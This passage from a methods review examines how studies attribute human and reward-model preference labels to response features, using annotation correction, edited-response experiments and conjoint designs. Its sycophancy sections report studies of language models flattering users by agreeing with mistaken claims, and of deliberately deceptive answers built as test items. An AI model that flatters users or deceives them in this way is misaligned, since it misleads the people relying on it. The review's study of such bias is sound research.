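where g is a prediction based on the model's annotation, Y is the expert's label, π is the chance that an expert checks the response, and S is 1 if one does and 0 if not. Suppose g is 0.2, the response really contains an error (Y = 1) and π is 0.1. The corrected value is 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2 if an expert checks the response and 0.2 otherwise, which averages out at 0.1 × 8.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1, the correct value. Researchers then use the corrected values as the outcome in their regression.

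Ludwig and colleagues correct a regression coefficient directly. They regress the model's errors in the expert-labelled subsample on the same variables as the main regression, then subtract the result from the uncorrected coefficient. In simulations with 5,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress, 250 expert labels were enough to remove nearly all the bias, and the corrected estimates were more precise than estimates from those 250 labels alone. The researcher must be able to define a correct label, which may be difficult for a concept such as "engaging". Ludwig and colleagues advise studying such a concept from several angles, including where models and experts disagree, instead of treating one model's output as the definition.

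These methods are easiest to apply when the annotated variable is the outcome, for example in a study of whether longer answers contain more errors. In a regression of preference labels, raters supply the outcome, and the cheap annotations are among the features. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, say that this case has received little attention and that the method in *PPI++* can fail there. They use a correction called predict-then-debias, which requires three regressions:

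corrected weight = weight from cheap annotations in the large sample + (weight from expert annotations in the subsample − weight from cheap annotations in the subsample).

In the earlier example, the large sample gave weights of 0.53 on correctness and 0.24 on length. Suppose that in the subsample the expert annotations give weights of 0.97 and 0.04, while the cheap ones give 0.51 and 0.27. Adding the differences between the expert and cheap weights to the large-sample weights gives corrected weights of 0.53 + 0.46 = 0.99 on correctness and 0.24 − 0.23 = 0.01 on length, so the weight on length, the false driver, falls almost to zero.

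Older corrections such as regression calibration require annotation errors to be unrelated to the outcome once the true feature is known. Annotators who are harsher on responses that raters disliked would violate that assumption. Kluger and colleagues note that predict-then-debias does not make it, but the method does require a checked subsample with known selection probabilities. Checking only the responses that a language model flagged, for instance, would reveal its false alarms but not the cases it missed.

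For rare features, a simple random subsample may contain too few examples to help. If 5% of responses contain an error, a random sample of 250 will include only about 12 such responses. The method allows researchers to check a larger share of flagged responses and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. For preference labels, experts should annotate both responses in each selected pair, because the regression uses the difference between the two responses' features.

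Correction also adds random variation when the subsample is small. Wang and Li tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on three collections of text. In a dataset of protest events, coefficients estimated from the models' uncorrected labels had a typical error of 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points. Their best correction, with 450 human labels, gave 4.1 to 4.3, and the human labels alone gave 5.2. But in a dataset of opinionated news sentences, one model's uncorrected probabilities gave a typical error of 16.8 points, which the same correction reduced to 11.3. A researcher needs the human labels to know whether correction is likely to reduce the error or increase it.

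Wang and Li also found that keeping a model's probabilities helps. A model may give the same label when it is 55% sure as when it is 99% sure, so keeping only the label discards information. With human correction, the probabilities gave smaller errors than the labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

These methods all bring the estimate closer to what it would have been if experts had annotated everything. They don't remove confounding, and as Fang and colleagues note, expert labels contain mistakes too. Experts might also record errors that the raters never noticed. "Contains an error" and "contains an error that raters notice" are different features when explaining preference labels, so the codebook has to specify which one annotators should record.

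### Annotation in perturbation studies

A perturbation study needs annotations to check what its edit changed. It can estimate the edit's effect without them, because the researcher knows who saw which version. Suppose one edit in ten failed and left the response unchanged. A true effect of six percentage points would then be measured as 5.4, and the researcher could recover it by dividing by 0.9. If annotators miss the failures, the researcher won't know to correct for them.

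Missed side effects are more serious. Inspectors who overlook most factual errors could approve a set of longer answers to which the editor had accidentally added false claims, and researchers would then attribute the effect of those claims to length. Language models are risky inspectors of their own edits because a model that doesn't detect a false claim when adding it may also miss it when checking. Agreement between models is weak evidence for the same reason.

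### Preference labels vary too

Raters don't always repeat their own preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in PRISM where the same person had rated identical or nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such a rating may not express a preference at all, since a routine greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

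Random variation in the ratings does less harm than errors in the features. In a linear regression of ratings, it makes the weights less precise without biasing them. It does, however, pull win rates toward 50%. If a fifth of raters' choices were coin flips, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. This affects both perturbation and regression.

The variation may not be purely random. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators judged harm rather than choosing between responses, and the consistent ones aren't necessarily right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve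 a reward model. They suggest showing annotators a small share of items twice, which would let researchers measure how much the labels in any study vary.

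## Do the two methods agree on the same feature?

Very few studies have measured the same feature both ways with human raters. The most direct comparison is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025). They edited answers to change one feature at a time, had people choose between the versions, and checked whether the same features correlated with the labels in an existing dataset. The two methods found preferences in the same direction for lists but in opposite directions for jargon. However, machines made most of the labels in that dataset, so not every difference comes from the methods.

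### Five features, edited and unedited

The five features were length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote every answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it. This is the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues. Three people judged each pair of rewrites and could declare a tie, and the majority decided the result. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited raters online for four of the features. The vagueness questions were mostly about research on language processing, so three of the authors judged those answers.

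The 2,500 unedited pairs came from Skywork, a collection of preference data for training reward models. Length was measured in tokens, and GPT-4o recorded whether each response contained lists, jargon or vague claims. The difference in each feature was then correlated with the label, in both the edited and the unedited pairs. The correlations with human choices in the edited pairs were similar to those in Skywork for length, vagueness and sycophancy. The correlation for structure was much higher in the edited pairs, and the correlation for jargon was lower.

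Correlations can exaggerate this kind of difference. Suppose that answers with a list win a share p of the pairs in which only one answer has a list, and that such pairs make up a share d of the dataset. If the order of the answers is random, the correlation between lists and labels is

(2p − 1) × √d.

Ideally, every edited pair differs in the feature, so d is 1. With a win rate of 65.5%, the correlation would be 0.31 if every pair differed, but only 0.16 if a quarter of them did. Raters with exactly the same taste for lists would therefore produce a lower correlation in the unedited data. Win rates among the pairs that differ are easier to compare:

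| Feature | Edited pairs: majority chose the version with more of it | Edited pairs: estimated share of individual votes | Skywork pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 74% | 65.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 34% | 54.4% |
| Length | 33.7% | 43% | – |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | about 50% | – |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 85 of 95 pairs for structure, 19 of 91 for jargon and 30 of 89 for length. These counts evidently leave out pairs without a clear majority. Each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 11 points.

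The second column roughly corrects for majority voting, which exaggerates preferences. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing one version, a majority of three will choose it about 65% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often raters sided with the majority (81% for structure, for example), which is enough to estimate the individual votes. The estimate assumes that raters agreed equally often whichever version won, and that dissenters chose the other version instead of declaring a tie. If some dissenters declared a tie, the true figures are a little further from 50%.

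### Who labelled the unedited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human preferences, but most of them are not. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the 81,973 pairs in the original collection:

| What determined the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People's helpfulness ratings | 7,221 | 9% |
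| A rule about refusals | 6,709 | 8% |

Liu and colleagues also list the last group as human-annotated, but nobody chose between the two responses. They marked refusals as preferred when the request was harmful and as rejected when it was harmless. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection, whose mix may differ somewhat. If the mix was similar, a random sample of 2,500 pairs would contain only about 220 whose labels came from people's ratings of the responses.

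The 65.5% and 54.4% figures therefore mostly describe the preferences of ArmoRM and GPT-4. Those preferences may partly reflect human ones, but they are a much weaker basis than human labels for testing whether the two methods agree about human raters.

The questions differed as well. For structure, jargon and length, people judged answers to single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, while more than a third of the Skywork pairs are about maths and another tenth about coding. Numbered steps may be more useful in a proof than in an answer about the benefits of exercise. The pairs that GPT-4 labelled were also designed to counteract biases such as a preference for length, so their rejected responses look well written but contain specific errors.

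The annotation may also be biased, because GPT-4o's prompts for identifying lists, jargon and vagueness labelled one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". This is unlikely to matter much for lists, which are easy to recognise. Whether a word counts as jargon is more debatable, so the labels could have influenced GPT-4o's answer.

### Lists win both ways

The two methods agree most clearly on structure, at least about the direction of its effect. Answers with lists won more often than answers without them in both the edited and the unedited pairs. Earlier regressions on PRISM ratings and Arena votes also gave lists a positive weight, though the Arena weight was tiny once the regression included length.

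Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the preference was stronger in the edited pairs because isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Their instructions may have added to the effect by asking raters to pay close attention to formatting as well as content. Raters also had to justify each choice in writing, and a list is an easy reason to give.

But isolating a feature can raise its win rate even if raters pay no more attention to it. Suppose a list adds one point to an answer's score in both natural and edited pairs, and everything else that affects the choice follows a bell curve. If those other influences have a standard deviation of 2.5 points in natural pairs and 0.8 in edited pairs, the list wins 65.5% of the natural pairs and 89.4% of the edited ones.

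The reward models' results support this explanation. They also favoured the structured version in 89.5% of the edited pairs, although they were trained on Skywork, where structured answers won only 65.5% of the time. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the contrast between two answers can't affect the scores. With most other differences removed, even a modest bonus for lists would decide nearly every pair.

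In their appendix, Bharadwaj and colleagues give the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy, and it doesn't mention lists. This is probably a copying error, because the edited versions would hardly have lost so consistently if they had kept their lists.

### Jargon and length

A more noticeable feature might have a larger effect, but that alone wouldn't turn a slight preference for jargon (54.4%) into a strong dislike (20.9%), so something else must explain the difference.

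Confounding is the obvious possible explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated simple correlations in the Skywork data without controlling for other features. Technical terms often appear in answers that are also more precise or more expert, so omitted-variable bias could make jargon look attractive even if every reader would prefer the same content in plain words. They similarly note that features in the training data occur alongside other, uncontrolled factors.

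Jargon also means different things in the two measurements. For the edited responses, GPT-4o was instructed to use "advanced jargon" suited to a technical audience. One edited answer about the benefits of exercise says that it "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". In the unedited pairs, GPT-4o only recorded whether a response contained jargon, so a maths solution using the correct terms could count. Readers might well welcome correct terms in a maths solution but dislike the jargon in the exercise answer.

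The result from the unedited pairs may not show a preference for jargon. A win rate of 54.4% is statistically distinguishable from 50% only if at least about 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon. If fewer did, one method shows a clear dislike of jargon and the other shows no detectable preference.

Length is more puzzling because the results don't divide by method. People usually rejected the longer version in the edited pairs, and the Skywork correlation was similar. In regressions on PRISM ratings and Arena votes, however, longer answers did better. The relationship between length and preference seems to vary across existing datasets, so the choice of method can't be the whole explanation.

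The edits probably explain some of the dislike of long answers. GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer and change nothing else, which mostly rules out useful additions. In the paper's example, a 10-word sentence grows to 41 words. The longer version adds some information, such as a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day, but it describes stronger muscles as "muscular fortification through resistance training". People who rejected that version may have been reacting to the jargon. In ordinary data, longer answers are often more useful too, so people can prefer them even if they dislike padding.

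Of the features compared, vagueness gives the least evidence about whether the two methods agree. Three authors who knew the purpose of the study judged the edited answers, while machines made most of the labels used in the regression. The edits also changed more than vagueness. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a long list of labelled points and the specific one is ordinary prose.

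### Sycophancy in existing labels

Several groups have measured sycophancy in different ways, so it allows a broader comparison. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used feature regression to test whether human feedback rewards sycophancy. The researchers drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. Each feature was 1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if they were similar.

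The regression used the usual σ curve but was Bayesian. It started from the assumption that most weights were close to zero and produced a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single best set. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The strongest features changed a response's chance of winning by up to about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest features, though truthfulness also helped.

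To check this result, Sharma and colleagues repeated the regression with a sixth of the data left out, and again with one feature at a time hidden. Belief-matching always ranked near the top, though authoritative writing sometimes ranked above it. Hiding a measured feature is a reasonable way to imitate a missing confounder, but it reveals little about confounders stronger than any feature GPT-4 recorded.

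Belief-matching has some advantage in the ranking because its effect combines two weights, while most of the other features have only one. GPT-4 had separately judged which response better matched the beliefs users stated and those they implied. The two weights were hard to tell apart, so Sharma and colleagues reported their combined effect.

The assumption that weights are close to zero, by contrast, lowers the estimated effect, much like the Lasso penalty in the study by Hosking and colleagues. If we ignore overlap between features, the reduction is about 1.3 percentage points for a feature that differs in half of the pairs and almost seven points for one that differs in a tenth. Many requests for help express no belief that a response could agree with, so the regression may well have underestimated how much people reward agreement when they have expressed one.

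A larger uncertainty is what GPT-4 counted as matching. The question it was given covered the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A response that gives a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe matches the user's preferences but isn't sycophantic. The regression controlled for truthfulness, which separates some false agreement from ordinary helpfulness, but this control is only as accurate as GPT-4's factual judgments.

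### Sycophancy in experiments

Sharma and colleagues also had people choose between sycophantic and truthful answers. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision. The truthful response to each corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong. To get the sycophantic one, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 was worse at identifying as false.

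This result is consistent with the regression, since raters who value both truth and agreement could produce both. The regression's weight on belief-matching applies when GPT-4 considered the two responses equally truthful, whereas in the experiment the agreeable response was always the false one.

The experiment also doesn't isolate sycophancy. The two responses made different arguments, and the researchers had picked the false one from thousands for its appeal. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the crowdworkers weren't the people who held the misconception. Agreement can't flatter a rater who has no opinion about carrots, so the experiment mainly tests whether people can recognise a persuasive falsehood.

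Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to changing agreement alone. They had a model write 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o then changed each answer to validate the user's view and mirror the user's wording, without overdoing it. In the 85 pairs where raters reached a clear majority, they chose the agreeable version about half the time.

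The margin of error is about 11 points either way, so this result is compatible with the regression. If individual raters chose the agreeable version 56% of the time, majorities of three would choose it about 59% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 59% from an even split would take about 240 pairs with a clear majority.

Most raters seem to have had no consistent preference between these versions. On average, 74% of the three raters sided with the majority, close to the 75% that coin flips would give. That share would probably be higher if the even split came from people strongly liking agreement on some questions and strongly disliking it on others. But the raters too were reading replies to someone else's opinion, and they might have felt differently about praise for their own.

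### When agreement is warranted

Agreeing with a correct statement is appropriate, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement in general from inappropriate agreement, which means going along with a claim that needs correction or qualification. The paper used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to judge the validity of users' claims and to grade each response on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation.

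They applied this to three datasets with human labels and calculated a gap: how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last column converts the gap into a win rate among the pairs that differed:

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Agreeable response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
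| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Arena only because its paired responses differed in agreeableness more often. When they did differ, the more agreeable response won equally often in both datasets.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they were about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. There were exceptions, such as invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where the gap was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The individual figures may be unreliable because some of these groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of around 15 points.

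For inappropriate agreement alone, the gaps shrink to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter users. The small gaps show that raters chose inappropriate agreement over something better in few of these pairs. They are much weaker evidence that raters don't favour such agreement, because the two responses had the same grade in 80% to 87% of pairs.

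When only one response in a pair agreed inappropriately, it won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are clearly above 50%, with margins of error of about two points. They are also close to the win rates for agreement in general, so raters in those datasets don't seem to have distinguished much between warranted and unwarranted agreement.

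The grading may partly explain why the two win rates look alike. Two other models also graded the Arena and HH-RLHF responses, and any two of the three models gave the same judgment on whether agreement was inappropriate 71% to 78% of the time, with kappas between 0.39 and 0.52. If some of the "inappropriate" agreement was really appropriate, the two win rates would look more alike than they should. The overall gaps stayed positive in all three datasets whichever model did the grading.

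### Definition, data or method?

Two of these studies use HH-RLHF, which helps to separate the possible causes. Sharma and colleagues estimate the effect of belief-matching at no more than about six points, or a win rate of 56%, while the grades from Bhattacharjee and colleagues give 59%. These results are close, considering that the studies define the feature differently and that Sharma and colleagues controlled for about 22 other features, while the later study only compared preferred with rejected responses.

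The choice of dataset made a larger difference. With the same grader and definition, agreeable responses won 59% of the time in Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people take on different roles in the two datasets. An Arena voter may just pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values and may encourage more deliberate judgment. The responses also differ, because Arena pairs usually come from two different models, and the more agreeable model may also be the better one.

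The effect of method is the hardest to isolate. The result from edited answers, about 50%, is lower than most of the figures from existing labels, but it comes from only 85 pairs, with invented questions and raters who weren't the user. Any of those differences, or chance, could explain a gap of six to nine points.

### The same comparison for a reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) applies both methods to a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo annotated the responses in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features. A regression then related those features to the reward model's scores, with a separate constant for each prompt. Harmless responses scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, and eloquent responses scored 0.81 points higher than others, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. A positive tone also raised the score.

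Revel and colleagues then had a small language model reword about 1,600 of the pairs while keeping their meaning. They tested which changes made the reward model stop agreeing with the human label. Only tone had a detectable effect. The odds that the model stopped agreeing rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

Tone therefore mattered in both tests, but eloquence mattered only in the regression. The perturbation test was less sensitive, since it used a hundredth of the pairs and counted a change in score only if it reversed the ranking. It also couldn't check the weights on harmlessness or helpfulness, because Revel and colleagues kept only the pairs in which those labels stayed the same. RATE also found that editing how positive the tone was affected reward models, while the apparent effects of length and complexity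 shrank. Neither result shows how people respond to tone.

### How far the agreement goes

For human raters, lists are the only feature here with a clear effect in the same direction under both methods, and even this result relies on a comparison with mostly machine-made labels. The estimates for sycophancy are compatible, but the experiment was too small to rule out much. The two methods conflict on jargon, and whether they agree on length depends on which dataset the edited answers are compared with.

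Two methods can agree and still share a mistake. Hosking and colleagues' regression and Wu and Aji's edited answers both suggest that factual errors lower an answer's rating only slightly. But both studies relied on crowdworkers who missed many of the errors, so their agreement isn't evidence that people care little about accuracy.

A proper test would have the same people judge edited and unedited answers to the same questions, with one definition of the feature and a regression that controls for the likely confounders. None of these studies did that. Bharadwaj and colleagues used different raters, questions and feature definitions for the two methods, and had at most 100 edited pairs for each feature.

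## Do effects found on edited responses hold for ordinary ones, and how can the methods be combined?

An experiment can accurately measure how its edits affect labels and still predict labels on ordinary responses poorly. The edited responses, the responses they are compared with, and the way raters read them may all differ from those in normal data collection.

### How edited responses differ from ordinary ones

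Edits are often larger than natural differences. Suppose two ordinary answers to the same prompt typically differ by 30 words, but a researcher lengthens answers by 150. If every 30 words adds 0.05 to an answer's score, the lengthened version beats the original σ(0.25), or 56%, of the time, while a 30-word difference would give the longer answer a win rate of only 51%. Scaling the result down to 30 words works only if the effect is proportional to length. Readers might like the first 30 extra words but dislike the rest so much that the experiment shows a penalty for length, even though the longer of two ordinary answers tends to win. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how much a feature varies in natural comparisons and keeping their edits within that range.

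A feature may also attract more attention when nothing else differs. Bharadwaj and colleagues explained the strong preference for lists in their edited pairs this way. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, raise a similar concern about surveys that change only a word or two of a text. People focusing on one component may judge it differently than when weighing several. The separate-groups design reduces this problem.

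The effect can also depend on the starting text. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer review 51 political science articles that used texts as treatments. Of the 29 survey experiments, 97% had only one text per condition. If such an experiment tests attack ads using one short ad about policy, its result may not hold for long ads or ads about character.

### Adding a first hedge and removing one of five

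Reber and colleagues distinguish two effects that a single average can hide. Let W be 1 for responses that have the feature and 0 for those that lack it:

effect among responses that have it = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1],

effect among responses that lack it = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 0].

The vertical bar means "among". Removing the feature from responses that have it estimates the first effect, and adding it to responses that lack it estimates the second. The overall average effect is the mean of the two, weighted by how common each kind of response is.

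Hedging shows how far apart they can be. Suppose an answer's win rate falls with each hedge, but by less each time:

| Hedges in the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 50% | 44% | 41% | 39.5% | 38.5% | 38% |

Adding a first hedge loses six points, while removing one of five gains only half a point. If 80% of answers have no hedges and 20% have five, the average effect of one hedge is 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −4.9 points. A developer who relied on that average and cut one hedge from every heavily hedged answer would expect those answers to gain 4.9 points each, but they would gain only half a point.

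Removing all five hedges would gain 12 points. That edit makes the effect among hedged answers twice that of adding one hedge to an unhedged answer, rather than a twelfth. Researchers therefore need to report both how much each edit changed and which answers they started from.

Reber and colleagues warn that an attribute's effect on responses that already have it can differ substantially from its effect on those that don't, and they see no general reason to expect the two to match. A gap can also come from the editing. Their appendix includes ten answers that GPT-4o rewrote twice to change how positive they were. Positive sentiment raised a reward model's score by an average of 0.030 for the four answers that were originally positive and 0.014 for the six that were negative. Nearly all of the difference comes from one answer, which GPT-4o made negative by turning a list of what a criminal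 justice degree can do for students into a list of what it can't. Without that answer, the averages are 0.016 and 0.014.

### Brunswik's case against the controlled experiment

Egon Brunswik, who developed the lens model, thought that psychologists carefully sampled many people but then tested them all in a few situations the experimenter had invented. He argued that claims about everyday judgment require a representative sample of everyday situations. In the 1940s, he applied this to perception by having an experimenter accompany a student through her daily life and ask her, at irregular intervals, to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

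He also objected to varying one cue while fixing the others, because this breaks correlations that people have learned to rely on. Readers may treat length as a sign of thoroughness because longer answers usually are more thorough. If an experiment shows them enough answers padded with filler, they may stop doing so, and the experiment will have changed the habit it was supposed to measure.

Experimenters can reply that preserving natural correlations also preserves confounders and collinearity. An experiment also doesn't have to resemble current conditions if it is meant to show what would happen under different ones. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, give the example of a survey about tax plans that were politically infeasible but essential for testing a theory. A developer considering a new style of answer has a similar need,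 because existing labels don't cover that style.

A study can take up much of both arguments. Brunswik's is strongest on how to choose the answers, the competing answers and the raters, while the experimenters' is strongest on how to vary the feature. Researchers can therefore draw starting answers at random from ordinary data, keep the answers they were originally compared with, and then randomise a single feature.

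### Regression to find candidates, edits to test them

The simplest way to combine the methods is to use regression to screen many features, then edit responses to test the few that look important. Confounding matters less in the screening stage because the regression only has to pick out features worth testing. The causal conclusion comes from the edits, and it is valid only if they change just the intended feature or have side effects that cancel out.

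Screening can miss drivers, such as features that never differ within a pair, so researchers should also test a few features they suspect for other reasons. The features at the top of the list probably got there partly by luck, so the experiment will tend to find smaller effects than the regression did. For the same reason, the experiment should use new judgments.

*RewardExplainer* automates this procedure for reward models, with a language model in place of the regression. The language model reads two responses to the same prompt and suggests features that might explain why the reward model scored one of them higher. A rewriter then adds each suggested feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Training on these results teaches the language model to suggest features that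 pass.

For one of the three reward models tested, 45.6% of the explanations GPT-4o suggested passed when added, 43.5% passed when removed, and 35.6% passed both tests. After Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, was trained on earlier results, 48.4% of its explanations passed both tests. Some failures may reflect poor rewriting rather than a wrong explanation.

Requiring that adding a feature raises the score and that removing it lowers the score gives some protection against a rewriter that improves every response it edits. General polish makes the first test easier to pass and the second harder. Adding features did succeed more often than removing them in 21 of the paper's 24 combinations of reward model and method, which is what polish would produce. But passing both tests doesn't show how large an effect is, and a feature may matter in the response pair where it was found and in few others.

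The same procedure would cost far more with human raters. Their individual choices are too noisy to confirm or reject a suggestion, so researchers would have to pool judgments of many answers edited in the same way. They could start with the features that Movva and colleagues discovered, since each has a plain description that an editor could follow.

### Varying several features at once

A factorial experiment randomises several features independently, so one study can estimate the effect of each feature and whether that effect depends on the others. If hedges, lists and extra length can each be present or absent, every answer needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions.

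Conjoint experiments apply this idea to choices between profiles, such as two political candidates whose age, party and policies the researcher has randomised. Slovic's invented companies worked similarly, though the stockbrokers rated them one at a time. In a list of attributes, a researcher can change a candidate's age without changing anything else. AI responses are harder to vary because the researcher must edit and inspect each version, and some combinations, such as a refusal that contains a full recipe, make no sense.

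A conjoint experiment usually reports each feature's effect averaged over the others:

average effect = sum of (effect in combination b × share of combination b),

where b is a combination of the other features, including those of the rival. The researcher sets the shares when designing the study. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every option an equal chance of appearing.

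That choice can change the conclusion, as they show with an earlier study in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates. Being a woman seemed to make no difference to support for congressional candidates (−0.09 percentage points). But two thirds of the invented Republicans were pro-choice or neutral on abortion, compared with 3 of 296 real Republican legislators. Being a woman raised support by 5.69 points when candidates' other attributes matched those of real Democrats in Congress, and lowered it by 1.98 points when they matched those of real Republicans.

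These two figures come from simulated experiments that treat a model of the original choices as the truth, so their margins of error are too narrow. Reweighting the original choices gave a similar estimate for Democrats, 6.17 points, but with much more uncertainty. Party explained less than a fifth of the change from −0.09, and the rest came from small contributions from many other attributes. For presidential candidates, the effect was similar under every mix because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

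The same arithmetic applies to hedging. Suppose a hedge lowers the score of a correct answer by eight points and raises the score of a wrong answer by two, and half of the answers in an experiment are correct. The average effect in the experiment is −3 points. If 90% of ordinary answers are correct, the average effect on them is 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 2 = −7 points.

To get the second figure from the experiment, the researcher weights each judgment by how common its combination is in natural data, divided by how common it was in the experiment. Judgments of correct answers get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and judgments of wrong answers get 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Unequal weights reduce precision, which the effective sample size measures:

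effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

With 500 judgments of each kind, this is 1,000² / 1,640, or about 610, so the 1,000 reweighted judgments give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't supply evidence about combinations that the experiment left out.

Using natural proportions from the start avoids most of the loss. To study a single feature, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend including it half the time and drawing the other features in their natural combinations. This requires data on how often each combination occurs. Researchers who know only how common each feature is separately can randomise each one at its natural rate, but their estimate will be correct only if there are no three-way interactions, such as a penalty for hedging that depends jointly on length and correctness.

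### Many texts, adjusted afterwards

Researchers can instead randomly assign many different texts to readers and adjust for the other ways the texts differ. This way, they don't have to hold everything else fixed, and the results cover a wider range of writing.

The adjustment is needed because random assignment doesn't prevent omitted-variable bias from a text's other features. In one of Fong and Grimmer's invented examples, attack ads reduce voter turnout by 8 percentage points, but the simple comparison gives 10.7 because the attack ads are less likely to discuss policy, and discussing policy raises turnout.

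Fong and Grimmer used the approach to study American support for protesters in Hong Kong. The target feature was a statement that the United States had made a commitment to Hong Kong. They wrote 100 versions of it and combined them at random with other arguments, which made 555,660 different texts possible. On a scale from 0 to 100, the statement raised support for helping the protesters by 5.2 points in 2019 and by 2.7 points when the experiment was repeated in 2020.

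A critic could object that texts with the statement were also more likely to mention dates from the 1980s and 1990s, which might make the commitment seem long-standing. Because some texts had the statement but no dates, and others had dates but no statement, Fong and Grimmer could add dates to the regression afterwards. The effects were then 4.7 and 2.5 points, almost the same as before. With only one text per condition, they would have had to run the experiment again.

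Fong and Grimmer note that text has an advantage because every possible confounder among its features is available to measure. They advise adjusting mainly for features that are common and likely to affect the outcome, and not for consequences of the target feature. For example, a study of attack ads shouldn't adjust for hostile tone, which is part of what makes an ad an attack. Similarly, a study of hedging shouldn't adjust for how unsure an answer sounds.

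### Adjusting for features nobody has listed

Researchers can only measure the confounders they think of. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) uses a language model's internal representations to adjust for the rest.

An open language model first writes each text or repeats an existing one word for word. The researcher records the model's internal representation of the text, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the version of Llama 3 used. A neural network then compresses this list into a summary that keeps the information, other than the target feature, that helps predict readers' ratings. Finally, the researcher estimates the feature's effect by comparing texts with similar summaries that differ in that feature. Adjusting for the full list instead would fail, as it does with any detailed embedding.

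The method assumes separability, meaning that someone could change the target feature without changing any other feature that affects readers. In simulations where this held, the method gave accurate estimates. When the target and a confounder were overlapping topics, it did badly, as did the older methods.

Imai and Nakamura also applied it to 5,291 ratings of congressional candidates' biographies. Only 7% of the ratings were for biographies that mentioned military experience. They estimate that a military background raised a candidate's rating by 4.9 points out of 100 (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7. Both put every biography's chance of mentioning military experience below 1% or above 99%, which suggests there were no comparable biographies for them to use. The true effect is unknown, so the simulations are better evidence for the new method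 than its more believable estimate here.

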